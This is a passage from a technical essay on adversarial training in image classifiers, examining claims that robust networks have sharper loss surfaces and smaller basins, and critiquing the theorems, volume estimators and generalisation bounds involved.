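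The second term takes this smooth form only for some attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker, the usual choice in image experiments, lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. That sum is linear except for a kink wherever a weight crosses zero. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the extra curvature of logistic regression therefore occurs only at kinks, like the one at θ = 0 in the one-weight example.

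### Two theorems about logistic regression

Liu and colleagues prove that if a logistic regression classifies every attacked training example correctly, a larger attack budget increases its curvature in every direction. In the proof, they fix the length of w at 1 before differentiating, because the length doesn't affect the predicted class. However, this changes the curvature by removing the second term and the −εŵ inside the first, so only the effect of lower confidence remains. In the example above, treating ‖w‖ as a constant gives a largest eigenvalue of 0.262 at ε = 0.5, nearly twice the true 0.138.

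Their theorem also compares budgets at a single setting of the weights. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, instead compare models trained with different budgets, each at its own optimum. They assume an ℓ2 attacker and a gradient of zero on each training example separately. The first term of the Hessian then vanishes, and what remains is

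> H = (ε / 2‖w‖) (I − ŵŵᵀ)

For weights of equal length, the curvature is proportional to the budget.

The theorem assumes that every example's gradient is zero at the minimum. This is much stronger than what holds at a real minimum, where only the average gradient is zero and the gradients of individual examples cancel out. The gradient for one example is −σ(−m)(yx − εŵ), and σ(−m) is never zero at finite weights, so yx must equal εŵ for every example in the dataset. All the images in one class would have to be the same point, and all the images in the other class its mirror image. Every attacked margin would be ε‖w‖ − ε‖w‖ = 0, so the model would give every attacked image a 50% chance of belonging to the right class. Every image would also need a length of exactly ε, so no dataset can satisfy the assumption at two different values of ε, yet the theorem compares two.

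So the theorem does not establish the result for real data. The term it isolates does exist, but it grows in proportion to ε only if confidence and the length of the weights stay the same. It can also disappear, because if some weights classify every attacked example correctly, training can keep increasing all the margins, which shrinks both terms of the Hessian towards zero. Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent with any constant step size does this under ℓ∞ attacks, and that the adversarial loss falls roughly as one over the number of steps. How sharp such a model looks therefore depends partly on when training stops.

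Yamada and colleagues also trained logistic regressions to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The top three eigenvalues of the Hessian grew almost linearly with the perturbation budget, while the length of the weight vector barely changed. Falling confidence probably explains a good part of this growth. The growth resembles the theorem's prediction, but it was also close to linear under ℓ∞ attacks, where the second term is zero away from the kinks.

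The sharper models in this experiment did not overfit. With the largest ℓ∞ budget, 76.5/255, robust accuracy was 95.40% on training images and 96.64% on test images. Yamada and colleagues count the growing absolute difference between training and test accuracy as a larger generalisation gap, but it does not show a failure to generalise, because test accuracy is the higher of the two.

### Random noise and deep networks

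Yamada and colleagues tested whether any noise in the training images would sharpen the loss by training the same logistic regression on images with uniform random noise, limited to the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations. The loss surface stayed much flatter than under adversarial training, and accuracy on the noisy training images never fell below 99.88%.

Random noise adds some curvature. If each pixel's noise is uniform between −ε and ε, the average Hessian contains xxᵀ + (ε²/3)I in place of xxᵀ. But a factor that depends on the model's confidence multiplies this whole expression. Random noise hardly lowers confidence because its effects on hundreds of pixels mostly cancel, while an attack's effects add up.

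The experiment is better evidence than the accompanying theorem, which shows that under random noise the curvature goes to zero as the gradient on each example does. A zero gradient on every example means an infinitely confident model under random noise, but a model with a 50% chance of being right in the adversarial theorem. Much of the contrast between the two theorems comes from this difference in certainty.

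For deep networks Yamada and colleagues have only experiments. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and plotted the adversarial loss along filter-normalised random directions. The surface became sharper as the budget grew. The robust generalisation gap mostly grew too:

| Budget ε | CIFAR-10, robust training accuracy | CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy | CIFAR-10 gap (points) | SVHN gap (points) |
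|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.00% | 93.89% | 5.11 | 3.87 |
| 4/255 | 81.90% | 69.73% | 12.17 | 10.01 |
| 8/255 | 63.81% | 50.98% | 12.83 | 19.14 |
| 12/255 | 50.83% | 36.69% | 14.14 | 27.65 |
| 16/255 | 47.56% | 25.61% | 21.95 | 31.34 |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires reducing the sharpness. The table alone doesn't show this, because the budget changed in every row, and a larger budget could widen the gap and sharpen the minimum without the sharpness causing the gap. The gap is also in robust accuracy, and each network was attacked at the budget it was trained with, so it is at best indirect evidence about clean accuracy.

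### Why the worst perturbation can jump

A deep network has no simple formula for the worst perturbation, but it is still possible to limit how abruptly the slope of the adversarial loss can change. Liu and colleagues assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes by at most L_θθ per unit of change in the weights, and by at most L_θx per unit of change in the input. For any two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, they then prove that

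> ‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θx

where L_ε is the adversarial loss. The proof has two steps. First, move the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ but keep the input that was worst for θ₁. The gradient changes by at most the first term. Then replace that input with the one that is worst for θ₂. Both inputs lie within ε of the original image, so they are at most 2ε apart, which gives the second term.

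In ordinary training ε is zero, so nearby weights have nearly equal gradients. With an attack, the second term stays the same size however close θ₁ and θ₂ are, so the gradient can jump. The loss itself stays continuous, because its steepness has the same limit with or without an attack.

Such jumps happen when two very different perturbations are almost equally damaging. The attacker uses the worse one, and a tiny change in the weights can switch which one is worse. The two losses are equal at the switch, so the adversarial loss is continuous, but its slope changes to that of the loss under the other perturbation.

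The one-weight example reaches the limit. As θ crosses zero from below, the worst input jumps from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the full distance of 2ε. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 is half the input, so L_θx is 0.5 there and the second term is 2ε × 0.5 = ε. With ε = 0.6, the slope jumps by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8.

The bound shows that jumps are possible in real networks, but not that they are common. Liu and colleagues therefore moved trained weights the same small distance in two opposite directions, reran the attack at both points and compared the perturbations. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the perturbations were very similar when the direction was random, but much less similar when it was the top eigenvector of the Hessian.

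The attack changes most along the sharpest direction, but this does not show that the changing attack causes the measured sharpness. The Hessian used to find that direction was computed with the attack held fixed. Any weight change that strongly affects the loss would probably also change the best attack.

Jumps help explain why adversarial training never fully converges. By standard theory, the gradient eventually vanishes in ordinary training on a smooth loss. For adversarial training, Liu and colleagues prove only a limit on how often the gradient is large. For example, their theorem allows it to exceed 4εL_θx in up to a third of the steps of a long run. This is consistent with the large final gradients they observed.

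### Does fitting attacked images require sharpness?

Xu and Zhang (2024) argue in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* that a network cannot reach a low adversarial loss without a few large Hessian eigenvalues. They have since revised the paper.

They start by treating the loss as linear in the image within the budget. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The worst ℓ2 attack then raises the loss by ε‖g‖, so adversarial training minimises the clean loss plus ε times the average length of g. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives

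> adversarial Hessian ≈ clean Hessian + ε × average of (JᵀJ / ‖g‖)

where the matrix J describes how g changes with the weights. The added term is never negative. Fitting attacked images requires a small g, and g is in the denominator, so the term should grow as training succeeds. Xu and Zhang add that robust networks rely on a limited set of features, which lines up the gradients of different images and concentrates the curvature in a few directions.

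The argument has several gaps. A small g does not guarantee a large ratio, because J can shrink too. When a logistic regression becomes more confident, J and g both fall roughly in proportion to σ(−m), and the ratio falls with them. A logistic regression that can classify every attacked example correctly is a counterexample, since its adversarial loss and its curvature go to zero together. The argument holds only if the network keeps g small by some means other than confidence.

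Xu and Zhang also drop several terms as negligible, but these terms are not negligible in logistic regression. In the worked example above, at a budget close to zero, the term they keep adds 0.127 to the trace of the Hessian per unit of budget. One dropped term subtracts 0.103 and another adds 0.069, so the true total is 0.093. The approximation gets the sign right here, but it is fairly close to the true total only because the two large dropped terms partly cancel.

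The ℓ∞ case is weaker still, because only pixels where the gradient is exactly zero contribute to the added term, and these should be rare in a trained network. Xu and Zhang use ℓ∞ attacks and hold them fixed when measuring the Hessian. This excludes the added term entirely, so their measurements can't confirm this mechanism.

### Eigenvalues during training

Xu and Zhang tracked the top 20 eigenvalues throughout training, whereas Liu and colleagues measured them only at the end. Xu and Zhang trained a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs using three methods: standard training, adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images in the worst direction to find flatter minima. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150.

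Under adversarial training, the eigenvalues stayed small for the first 100 epochs. They rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150 and kept rising afterwards, during robust overfitting. Under ordinary training, they also rose after the first cut in the learning rate, but dropped almost to zero after the second. AWP limited the growth under adversarial training, though its training loss stayed higher.

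The learning rate explains the timing. With the momentum setting that Xu and Zhang used, training becomes unstable in any direction with curvature above 3.8 divided by the learning rate. Each cut in the learning rate raises that limit, from 38 to 380 and then to 3,800. The higher limit lets the weights enter sharper regions but does not force them to, since the ordinary network ended up in a flat region.

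Confidence is the simplest explanation for the difference. The ordinary network fits its training images almost perfectly, so p(1 − p) is close to zero for nearly all of them. The adversarially trained network is trained on new attacks at every step and remains unsure about many images. Xu and Zhang suggest that the ordinary network is flatter because the randomness of training steers large networks towards flat regions. Both explanations could be true. The comparison also uses different losses, since they measured the ordinary network on the clean loss and the other two on the adversarial loss.

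Results from other datasets fit the confidence explanation. The eigenvalues were much larger on CIFAR-100, which is harder than CIFAR-10, and smaller on SVHN, which is easier. Xu and Zhang suggest that a harder task leaves more training images close to the decision boundary, where confidence is low. The eigenvalues also rose as the budget increased from 2/255 to 12/255, consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings. Changing the batch size from 64 to 256 had little effect on the eigenvalues.

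Adversarial training does not always lead to a sharper solution. Feng and Paudice trained networks using full-batch gradient descent with a large, fixed step size η. In ordinary training, sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there, as earlier studies had found. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated and drifted down to well below 2/η. This pattern held across several architectures, datasets and attacks. One possible reason is that abrupt changes in the gradient keep pushing the weights out of sharp regions of the loss.

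The high curvature of robust networks may therefore depend on the small learning rates usually used at the end of training. Liu and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold twice when training their ResNet18 networks, at the same epochs as Xu and Zhang.

### The clean loss surface

The second term of the logistic Hessian and the jumps in the worst perturbation affect only the adversarial loss surface. Adversarial training can increase curvature on the clean loss surface only by leading to different weights.

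Adversarial training could increase curvature by shortening the weights, as logistic regression illustrates. The attacker's gain, ε‖w‖, acts as a penalty on long weights. When some attacked examples are impossible to classify correctly, longer weights increase their loss, so a larger budget tends to favour shorter weights and lower confidence. Suppose adversarial training shortened the weights in the worked example from (2, 0) to (1, 0). The clean margin would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the largest eigenvalue of the clean loss would rise from 0.113 to 0.373. But the eigenvalue multiplied by the squared length of the weights, a relative measure of sharpness, would fall slightly, from 0.45 to 0.37. The two models would classify every clean input identically, so the extra sharpness would not reduce clean accuracy.

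## Do robust models occupy smaller basins?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of basin volume for an adversarially trained network of standard size. The claim that robust models occupy smaller basins is a weak inference from their sharpness, because the sharpness measurements cover only a few of the directions that determine volume. It is certain that fewer weight settings have low loss under attack than on clean images, but this comparison covers all of weight space and doesn't determine the size of the basin around any one network.

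### Twenty eigenvalues out of eleven million

In logarithms, the earlier formula for the volume of a quadratic basin becomes

> log V = constant − ½ (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_N)

where the λᵢ are the Hessian eigenvalues. The constant depends on the number of weights and on how far the threshold lies above the minimum. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so the sum has about 11 million terms. The measurements by Liu and colleagues cover the 20 largest.

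| Change in a ResNet18 | Orders of magnitude by which volume shrinks |
|---|---|
| The 20 largest eigenvalues rise tenfold | 10 |
| Every eigenvalue rises by 1% | about 24,000 |
| Every eigenvalue doubles | about 1.7 million |

The volume therefore depends mainly on the many small eigenvalues. If the 20 largest rose tenfold and all the others fell by one part in 100,000, the basin would still grow. Shrinking the weights of a rescalable network by 29% also produces the change in the last row of the table, without affecting how the network classifies images. Volumes, like eigenvalues, therefore need to be corrected for the size of the weights.

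The sum of the eigenvalues (the trace) does not determine a basin's volume either. In two dimensions, a basin with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1 has 2.3 times the area of one with eigenvalues 1 and 1, although both pairs have the same sum. So the slightly larger final-layer trace that Walter and colleagues found in a robust network does not show that its basin is smaller.

The formula also assumes that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive. In real networks, many eigenvalues are close to zero, and the basin's width in those directions depends on how the loss behaves farther from the minimum, which the Hessian at the minimum does not describe.

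### Measuring volume along random directions

Nobody can compute 11 million eigenvalues accurately, so researchers estimate volume by sampling. The usual method, from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019), averages r^N over random directions, where r is again the distance from the trained weights to the edge of the basin. Fan and colleagues use 500 directions per network, which takes 50,000 passes over the dataset.

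Because this average raises each radius to the power N, the number of weights, it depends almost entirely on the largest radius in the sample, r_max. In a network with a million weights, a direction with a radius of 1.01 contributes 10^4,321 times as much as one with a radius of 1. The log volume is therefore roughly N log r_max. Scherlis and Belrose saw this even in a network with 4,810 weights, where the estimate from 3,000 directions nearly matched the largest single sample.

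The average is correct in principle, but with a realistic number of samples it almost always greatly underestimates the volume. A random direction has a small component along every eigenvector, including the steep ones, which limit how far it extends. In a quadratic basin, the squared radius along a typical direction is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths, whereas the true volume depends on their geometric mean. If half of the half-widths are 1 and half are 10, a typical direction has a radius of about 1.41, but a ball with the same volume as the basin has a radius of 3.16. With a million weights, the estimate would be too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude. The missing volume lies in directions so rare that even 500 million samples would miss them.

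Scherlis and Belrose show that the chance of overestimating a basin's volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so an estimate is a safe lower bound. Comparing two networks by their lower bounds is less safe, because the network with the larger bound could still have the smaller basin.

This bias matters particularly for robust networks because it exaggerates the effect of a few large eigenvalues, so the usual method could show an enormous loss of volume where there was almost none. Suppose a network with 11 million weights has 20 eigenvalues equal to 100 and the rest equal to 0.001. If adversarial training raised the 20 to 1,000 and changed nothing else, the true volume would shrink by 10 orders of magnitude. The estimate from a typical random direction would shrink by about two million orders of magnitude, and the largest of 500 such estimates by about one million.

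Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flat directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They multiply each random direction by a matrix that stretches the flat axes and squeezes the steep ones. If the basin were perfectly quadratic, using the inverse square root of the Hessian as this matrix would turn the basin into a ball, and a single sample would give its exact volume. For large networks, they approximate the matrix from the running averages of squared gradients kept by Adam, a common training algorithm. This gave clearly larger, and therefore better, estimates for an image classifier and a language model. They were surprised that using the whole Hessian barely helped in their smallest network, where they could compute it. They say it is still unclear how close any of their estimates are to the true volume.

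Fan and colleagues accept these flaws but argue that the differences between the networks they compare are larger than the errors. Their trends held when they used only 50 directions. This is reasonable evidence for their own comparisons, but not for comparisons involving robust networks, which have a few very steep directions that this method handles badly.

Even a perfect average would cover only the region that straight lines can reach. In the two-weight network from the discussion of rescaling, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and its lowest points form a curve that runs through (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) and continues forever. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount t from (1, 1) gives a loss of ½t⁴, which crosses a threshold of 0.1 at t = 0.67. The straight line leaves the valley there, although the valley continues. Fan and colleagues suggest that a local measure may still be more useful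 than the full volume, since networks far apart in the same valley can perform very differently on test data.

### Fewer weights have low loss under attack

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so the adversarial loss at any setting of the weights is at least as high as the clean loss. The settings with adversarial loss below a given threshold are therefore a subset of those with clean loss below it, and their volume cannot be larger. By the same reasoning, the set for a large perturbation budget lies inside the set for a small one. This holds for any architecture, dataset and threshold.

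The last column of the table shows the shrinkage in the one-weight example. It gives the probability that a weight drawn from a standard normal distribution has a loss below 0.5.

| Budget ε | Weights with adversarial loss below 0.5 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ < −0.43 | 33% |
| 0.6 | θ < −1.08 | 14% |
| 1.2 | none | 0% |

Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers. As the attack budget increases, the version space, which is the set of weights that classify every attacked training example correctly, shrinks or stays the same. They caution that their analysis of linear models does not extend to deep networks, where the loss is not convex. But this result does not require convexity, because weights that withstand a large attack on an image also withstand a smaller one in any architecture.

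The shrinkage can be enormous in the perceptron, a classical model from statistical physics. A perceptron is a linear classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) reviews how to calculate its Gardner volume, the volume of weights that classify every training example correctly with at least a given margin. If the weight vector has length √N and the margin is y w·x/√N, an ℓ2 attack with budget ε lowers the margin by exactly ε, so withstanding the attack means having a margin of at least ε.

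Suppose there are 1,000 weights and 200 training inputs made of random normal numbers. A given weight vector classifies an input correctly with probability 0.5, and does so with a margin of at least 1 with probability 0.159. Averaged over random datasets, the share of weight vectors that fit all 200 examples is 0.5^200, or about 10^−60. The share that also withstand an attack with budget 1, which changes an input by only about 3% of its length, is 0.159^200, or about 10^−160.

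Under the volume hypothesis, such a shrinkage in total volume would help explain why ordinary training does not produce robust networks by chance. It would not show that the basin around any one robust network is smaller.

### Rare solutions can have large basins

In the perceptron, the clean basin is the same size for robust and ordinary solutions, if the basin is defined as all weights that make no errors on clean training examples. Each example rules out half of the sphere of possible weight vectors, and the weights left after all the examples form a single convex region. Robust solutions lie inside it, away from its edges. Straight lines (here arcs of the sphere) connect any two points in a convex region without leaving it, so an estimator would find the same volume whether it started at a robust solution or a fragile one. The region of weights that also withstand the attack is smaller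 than the clean basin.

*Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) studies a perceptron whose weights are each +1 or −1, trained on random patterns. In this model, the counterpart of a large basin is a solution with many other solutions nearby, where distance is the share of weights that differ. Solutions with a positive margin are exponentially rarer than those with none, but a typical one has exponentially many other solutions around it, and at short distances almost every setting of the weights is also a solution. A typical solution with no margin is isolated, and reaching the nearest other solution means flipping a fixed share of all the weights.

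Most neighbours of a high-margin solution have smaller margins than it does. If we count only the neighbours whose margin is at least as large, the typical high-margin solution is also isolated. It sits in a wide region of the clean loss surface but at an isolated point on the adversarial one. Baldassi and colleagues found a similar geometry in networks with one hidden layer.

*The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (2023) studies a variant of the perceptron in which the required margin is negative, so some errors are allowed and the set of solutions is not convex. It finds that solutions with a large enough margin are still connected to typical solutions by direct paths. An estimator that measures volume along such paths could therefore cover more of the region when it starts from a robust solution than from an ordinary one.

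The intuition behind all three models is that a small change in the weights moves the decision boundary slightly, and training examples far from the boundary keep their labels. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* uses the same intuition to explain why classifiers with wide margins have wide basins.

There are good reasons to doubt that deep networks behave like these models. If they did, robust networks would have larger clean basins, and smaller basins could not explain their lower accuracy. The models compare solutions that all fit the training data, whereas a deep network trained against strong attacks often fails to fit many of the attacked images. The models also count errors, so confidence has no influence on the result, although it strongly affects the cross-entropy loss. And a deep network can resist attacks by making its features less sensitive to changes in the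 image, which need not make it tolerant of changes to its weights. The models do show that individual basins can be larger even when their total volume is smaller.

### A fixed threshold can give a robust network no volume at all

Fan and colleagues mostly use a loss threshold of 0.1. This works for ordinary image classifiers, which usually reach a much lower training loss, but many robust networks never get below 0.1.

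For example, the ResNet18 that Yamada and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 misclassified 36.19% of its attacked training images. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss on that image is at least 0.69. These images therefore add at least 0.25 to the average adversarial loss. The loss at the trained weights is already above the threshold, so the basin has zero volume, however flat the surface is around them.

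The clean loss is lower, but it can also stay above 0.1. A network that assigned a probability of 0.8 to the correct class for every clean training image would have perfect training accuracy but a loss of 0.22, so it would have no basin under the 0.1 cutoff.

Raising the threshold produces a different distortion. Suppose an ordinary network ends training with a loss of 0.001, a robust one ends with 0.25, and their Hessians are identical. With a threshold of 0.3, the ordinary network's loss can rise by 0.299 before it reaches the edge of the basin, while the robust network's loss can rise by only 0.05. For a quadratic basin in 11 million dimensions, this difference alone makes the robust basin about 4.3 million orders of magnitude smaller. The comparison would mostly reflect the robust network's poorer fit to its training data.

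Another option is to set the threshold a fixed amount above each network's own final loss. Both networks then have the same headroom, so the volume depends on the shape of the loss surface. But the two basins then contain networks with different levels of loss. The volume hypothesis is about solutions that fit the data about equally well, and it provides no obvious way to weigh a worse fit against a larger basin.

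The word "basin" is also problematic because adversarial training does not minimise the clean loss. A robust network may therefore sit on a slope of the clean loss surface, as the one-weight model does at θ = 0. One can still measure the region around such a point where the clean loss stays below a threshold, but the quadratic formula no longer gives its volume.

### Volume defined by behaviour

Scherlis and Belrose mostly avoid the threshold problem because their "local volume" covers the region around the trained weights where the network's predictions barely change, whatever its loss. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They usually limit the average divergence to 0.01 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The divergence is zero at the trained weights,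 so every network has some local volume, however badly it fits its data.

They then weight each point of the region by the probability density of the starting weights, usually a bell curve centred on zero. This keeps the volume finite and favours networks with small weights. If adversarial training made the weights smaller, the region around them might shrink, but its density would rise, so the weighted volume could either rise or fall.

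Local volume also depends on confidence. For a two-class model, the curvature of the KL divergence with respect to the score is p(1 − p), the same factor as for the cross-entropy loss. This factor grows as confidence falls, so other things equal, a less confident network has a smaller local volume even if it classifies every image the same way. Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit on the KL divergence over a wide range and found that the volume grew roughly as the limit's N/2 power, as in a quadratic basin. A factor that raises all the eigenvalues even slightly would therefore shrink the volume enormously.

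The best-known evidence linking small volumes to poor accuracy comes from poisoned networks. Researchers poison a network by training it to fit the ordinary training data but do badly on a separate set of images. Scherlis and Belrose did this with a 3.4-million-weight version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network ended with a smaller local volume than a normally trained one, both on held-out images and on the clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

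During much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time the two networks' losses on held-out images began to diverge. Scherlis and Belrose think the poison slowed learning at first. Local volume tends to shrink as a network learns, so the poisoned network had the larger volume because it had learned less. Later, it memorised the bad examples and its volume dropped.

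A robust network could resemble either phase. It fits its training images less well than an ordinary network, which might give it a larger local volume, but it must also classify perturbed versions of every image correctly, which might make the volume smaller. We can't tell from the poisoned networks which effect is larger, because their training directly rewards mistakes on held-out images, whereas adversarial training rewards correct answers on harder versions of the training images. Scherlis and Belrose did not measure any adversarially trained networks.

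### The local learning coefficient

A second approach asks how quickly the volume shrinks as the threshold is lowered towards the minimum. Let V(c) be the volume of the region near a minimum where the loss is less than c above its lowest value. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe the behaviour for small c as

> V(c) ∝ c^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ, written here without a subscript, is the local learning coefficient and not an eigenvalue. A lower coefficient means that more volume remains as the tolerance gets stricter. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πc, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ = ¼. Making the tolerance 16 times stricter shrinks the first region 16-fold but only halves the second.

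In a quadratic basin with N weights, the learning coefficient λ is N/2 whatever the eigenvalues are. Curvature affects only the constant in front of c^λ, so two quadratic basins can differ in volume by millions of orders of magnitude and have the same coefficient. The coefficient is lower if the loss does not rise quadratically in some directions. For example, the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has a coefficient of ½ instead of 1 because its loss is constant along a curved valley.

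To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues start at the trained weights and take many small gradient steps with added noise, while a pull of strength γ keeps the weights from wandering off. If n is the number of training examples, the estimate is

> λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the trained weights)

This estimate depends on sharpness, even though sharpness is absent from the definition. In a quadratic basin, a direction with curvature λᵢ contributes ½a/(a + γ), where a = nλᵢ/log n. This is nearly ½ for a steep direction, where a is much larger than γ, and nearly zero for a very flat one, so the estimate is roughly half the number of steep directions. Raising the top 20 eigenvalues would hardly change it, since each of those directions already contributes nearly ½.

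Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the estimator on linear networks, whose true learning coefficients are known from theory, and found it accurate up to 100 million weights. With suitable adjustments, it also gave the same answer after they rescaled the layers of a ReLU network. Its accuracy is less certain for deep nonlinear networks, because nobody knows their true coefficients. Lau and colleagues have used it on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower coefficients and better test accuracy.

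*Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Singular Learning Theory*, an informal project, seems to be the only direct comparison with adversarially trained networks, and its result goes against the smaller-basin idea. It trained small fully connected networks to sort synthetic 3×3-pixel images into three classes. Ordinary and robust networks were both trained for 100 epochs, the robust ones with PGD attacks on half the images in each batch. A third group was ordinary networks fine-tuned for 50 more epochs on attacked images only. Across 15 architectures, with one to three hidden layers of 8 to 128 units, the ordinary networks had the highest learning coefficients per weight, followed by the robust networks and then the fine-tuned ones. Networks that were easier to attack mostly had higher coefficients.

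Lower confidence cannot easily explain this result, because it would make the loss steeper and raise the estimates for robust networks. But the experiment is very different from the setting in which robust networks lose accuracy, since the images have nine pixels and the attacks cover only half of each batch. The write-up also does not specify whether the coefficients describe the clean or the adversarial surface. The difference did not appear in a separate run with three hidden layers of 16 units, where the ordinary network's coefficient spiked early in training and then settled at the same value as the robust network's.

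Some estimates for individual images were negative, which is impossible at a true minimum. This happens when the noisy steps reach weights with lower loss than the trained weights. The same problem could arise with any robust network measured on the clean loss surface, where its weights need not be at a minimum. Even a reliable difference in learning coefficients would not show which basin is larger at a practical threshold, because the constant in front of c^λ could outweigh the exponent.

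## How could a smaller basin lower accuracy?

Nobody has properly measured the basins of robust networks. If those basins are smaller, their size could be related to lower clean accuracy in at least three ways.

Some settings of the weights might make a network both robust and as accurate as an ordinary one, but fill so little of weight space that training never finds them. Training would instead end at a robust solution with a larger basin and lower accuracy.

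Networks in small basins might generalise worse. In that case, training would find a robust network that fits the training data, but the network would do badly on new images because its basin is small.

Alternatively, basin volume might not affect accuracy. Robust networks may compute more complex functions, though that claim needs its own evidence, and complex functions may need more precisely set weights. The small basin would then be a by-product of this complexity, and something else would lower accuracy.

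These explanations disagree about what would happen if somebody trained robust networks into larger basins without changing the budget or the robustness.

| Explanation | Volumes that matter | Effect of a larger basin on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed solutions | Accurate robust solutions against all other robust solutions | None expected, and possibly a loss |
| Worse generalisation | The basin of the trained network | A gain, through a smaller clean generalisation gap |
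| By-product | None | A change only if the network's function also changes |

The missed-solution explanation depends on how the volumes of different robust networks compare, not on whether robust networks are sharper than ordinary ones. If it is right, the robust network that training finds should have a *larger* volume than the accurate robust one it missed. Knowing that robust solutions are rare overall doesn't help either, because their total volume could be the same whether accurate networks make up 99% of them or one in 10^100.

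### The argument from PAC-Bayes

The best argument that a small basin is itself harmful comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that gives guarantees for randomly drawn networks. Choose a probability distribution P over the weights before looking at the data, and another one, Q, afterwards. By one standard version of the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

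> test error ≤ training error + √( [KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ)] / 2m )

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q, and the KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from P.

Volume enters the bound if P is the distribution of the starting weights and Q is the same distribution restricted to a basin B. The divergence is then log(1/P(B)), where P(B) is the chance that random starting weights land in the basin. Networks in the basin fit the training data well, so the training error is small, and the guarantee gets weaker as the basin shrinks. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) uses an objective of this type, which adds the training error of a network with random weights to a penalty that favours large regions, especially ones near the starting point.

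The description-length argument leads to the same quantity. Specifying the basin takes about log₂(1/P(B)) bits, and halving its width in every direction adds one bit per weight.

Applied directly to basins, the theorem probably guarantees nothing for either ordinary or robust networks, because their basins are too small. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, if random weights land in a basin once in 10^1,000 tries, the theorem limits the gap between training and test error to 15 percentage points. At one in 10^10,000 the limit is 48 points, and beyond about one in 10^43,000 it exceeds 100 points, which rules nothing out. Basins in networks with millions of weights are probably much rarer than that, since modest changes in curvature alone can shrink them by far more.

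The argument also shows only that a large enough basin guarantees good generalisation. A network in a small basin may still generalise well, just as a network whose weights need many digits may still compute a function with a short description.

### Does training avoid small basins?

For training to miss accurate robust solutions because they are small, it has to favour large volumes. The best-known evidence that it does comes from poisoned networks. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN with the loss

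> (1 − β) × average of −log p on the training images + β × average of −log(1 − p) on the poison images

where p is the probability of the correct class and β sets the dose of poison. The second term is low when the network misclassifies the poison images, which come from the same source as the training images. With ordinary training, the network classified 97.1% of test images correctly. The poisoned network managed only 28.2%, although both fit the training set perfectly. In these experiments, the basins around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

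This difference looks smaller per weight. In a network with 269,722 weights, like the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a basin 9% wider in every direction would have about 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. They also use this effect to explain why training avoids bad solutions, since in so many dimensions even a slightly narrower region is almost impossible to hit.

Poisoned networks show that terrible solutions can have small basins, but the missed-solution explanation requires that good solutions can have basins too small to find. Huang and colleagues ran a suggestive experiment with red and blue points arranged in rings. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, a small network learned a circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, the network instead learned a boundary that picked out red points individually and stayed away from the more numerous blue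 ones. A circle would have been simpler, but it would have passed very close to many points, so small changes to the weights would have caused errors, roughly as expected of a missed solution. However, they give only two examples and don't measure the circular solution's volume.

A tight boundary is also not always hard to find. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, narrowed the gap between two ring-shaped classes until the inner ring's radius was nine-tenths of the outer ring's. All 100 networks still separated the classes perfectly on training and test data.

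### Guessing the weights

A more direct test is to guess a network's weights instead of training them. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) drew every weight at random, checked whether the network classified all the training examples correctly, and tried again if it did not. This "guess and check" method picks solutions in proportion to their volume. If guessed networks generalise as well as trained ones, volume is enough to explain generalisation.

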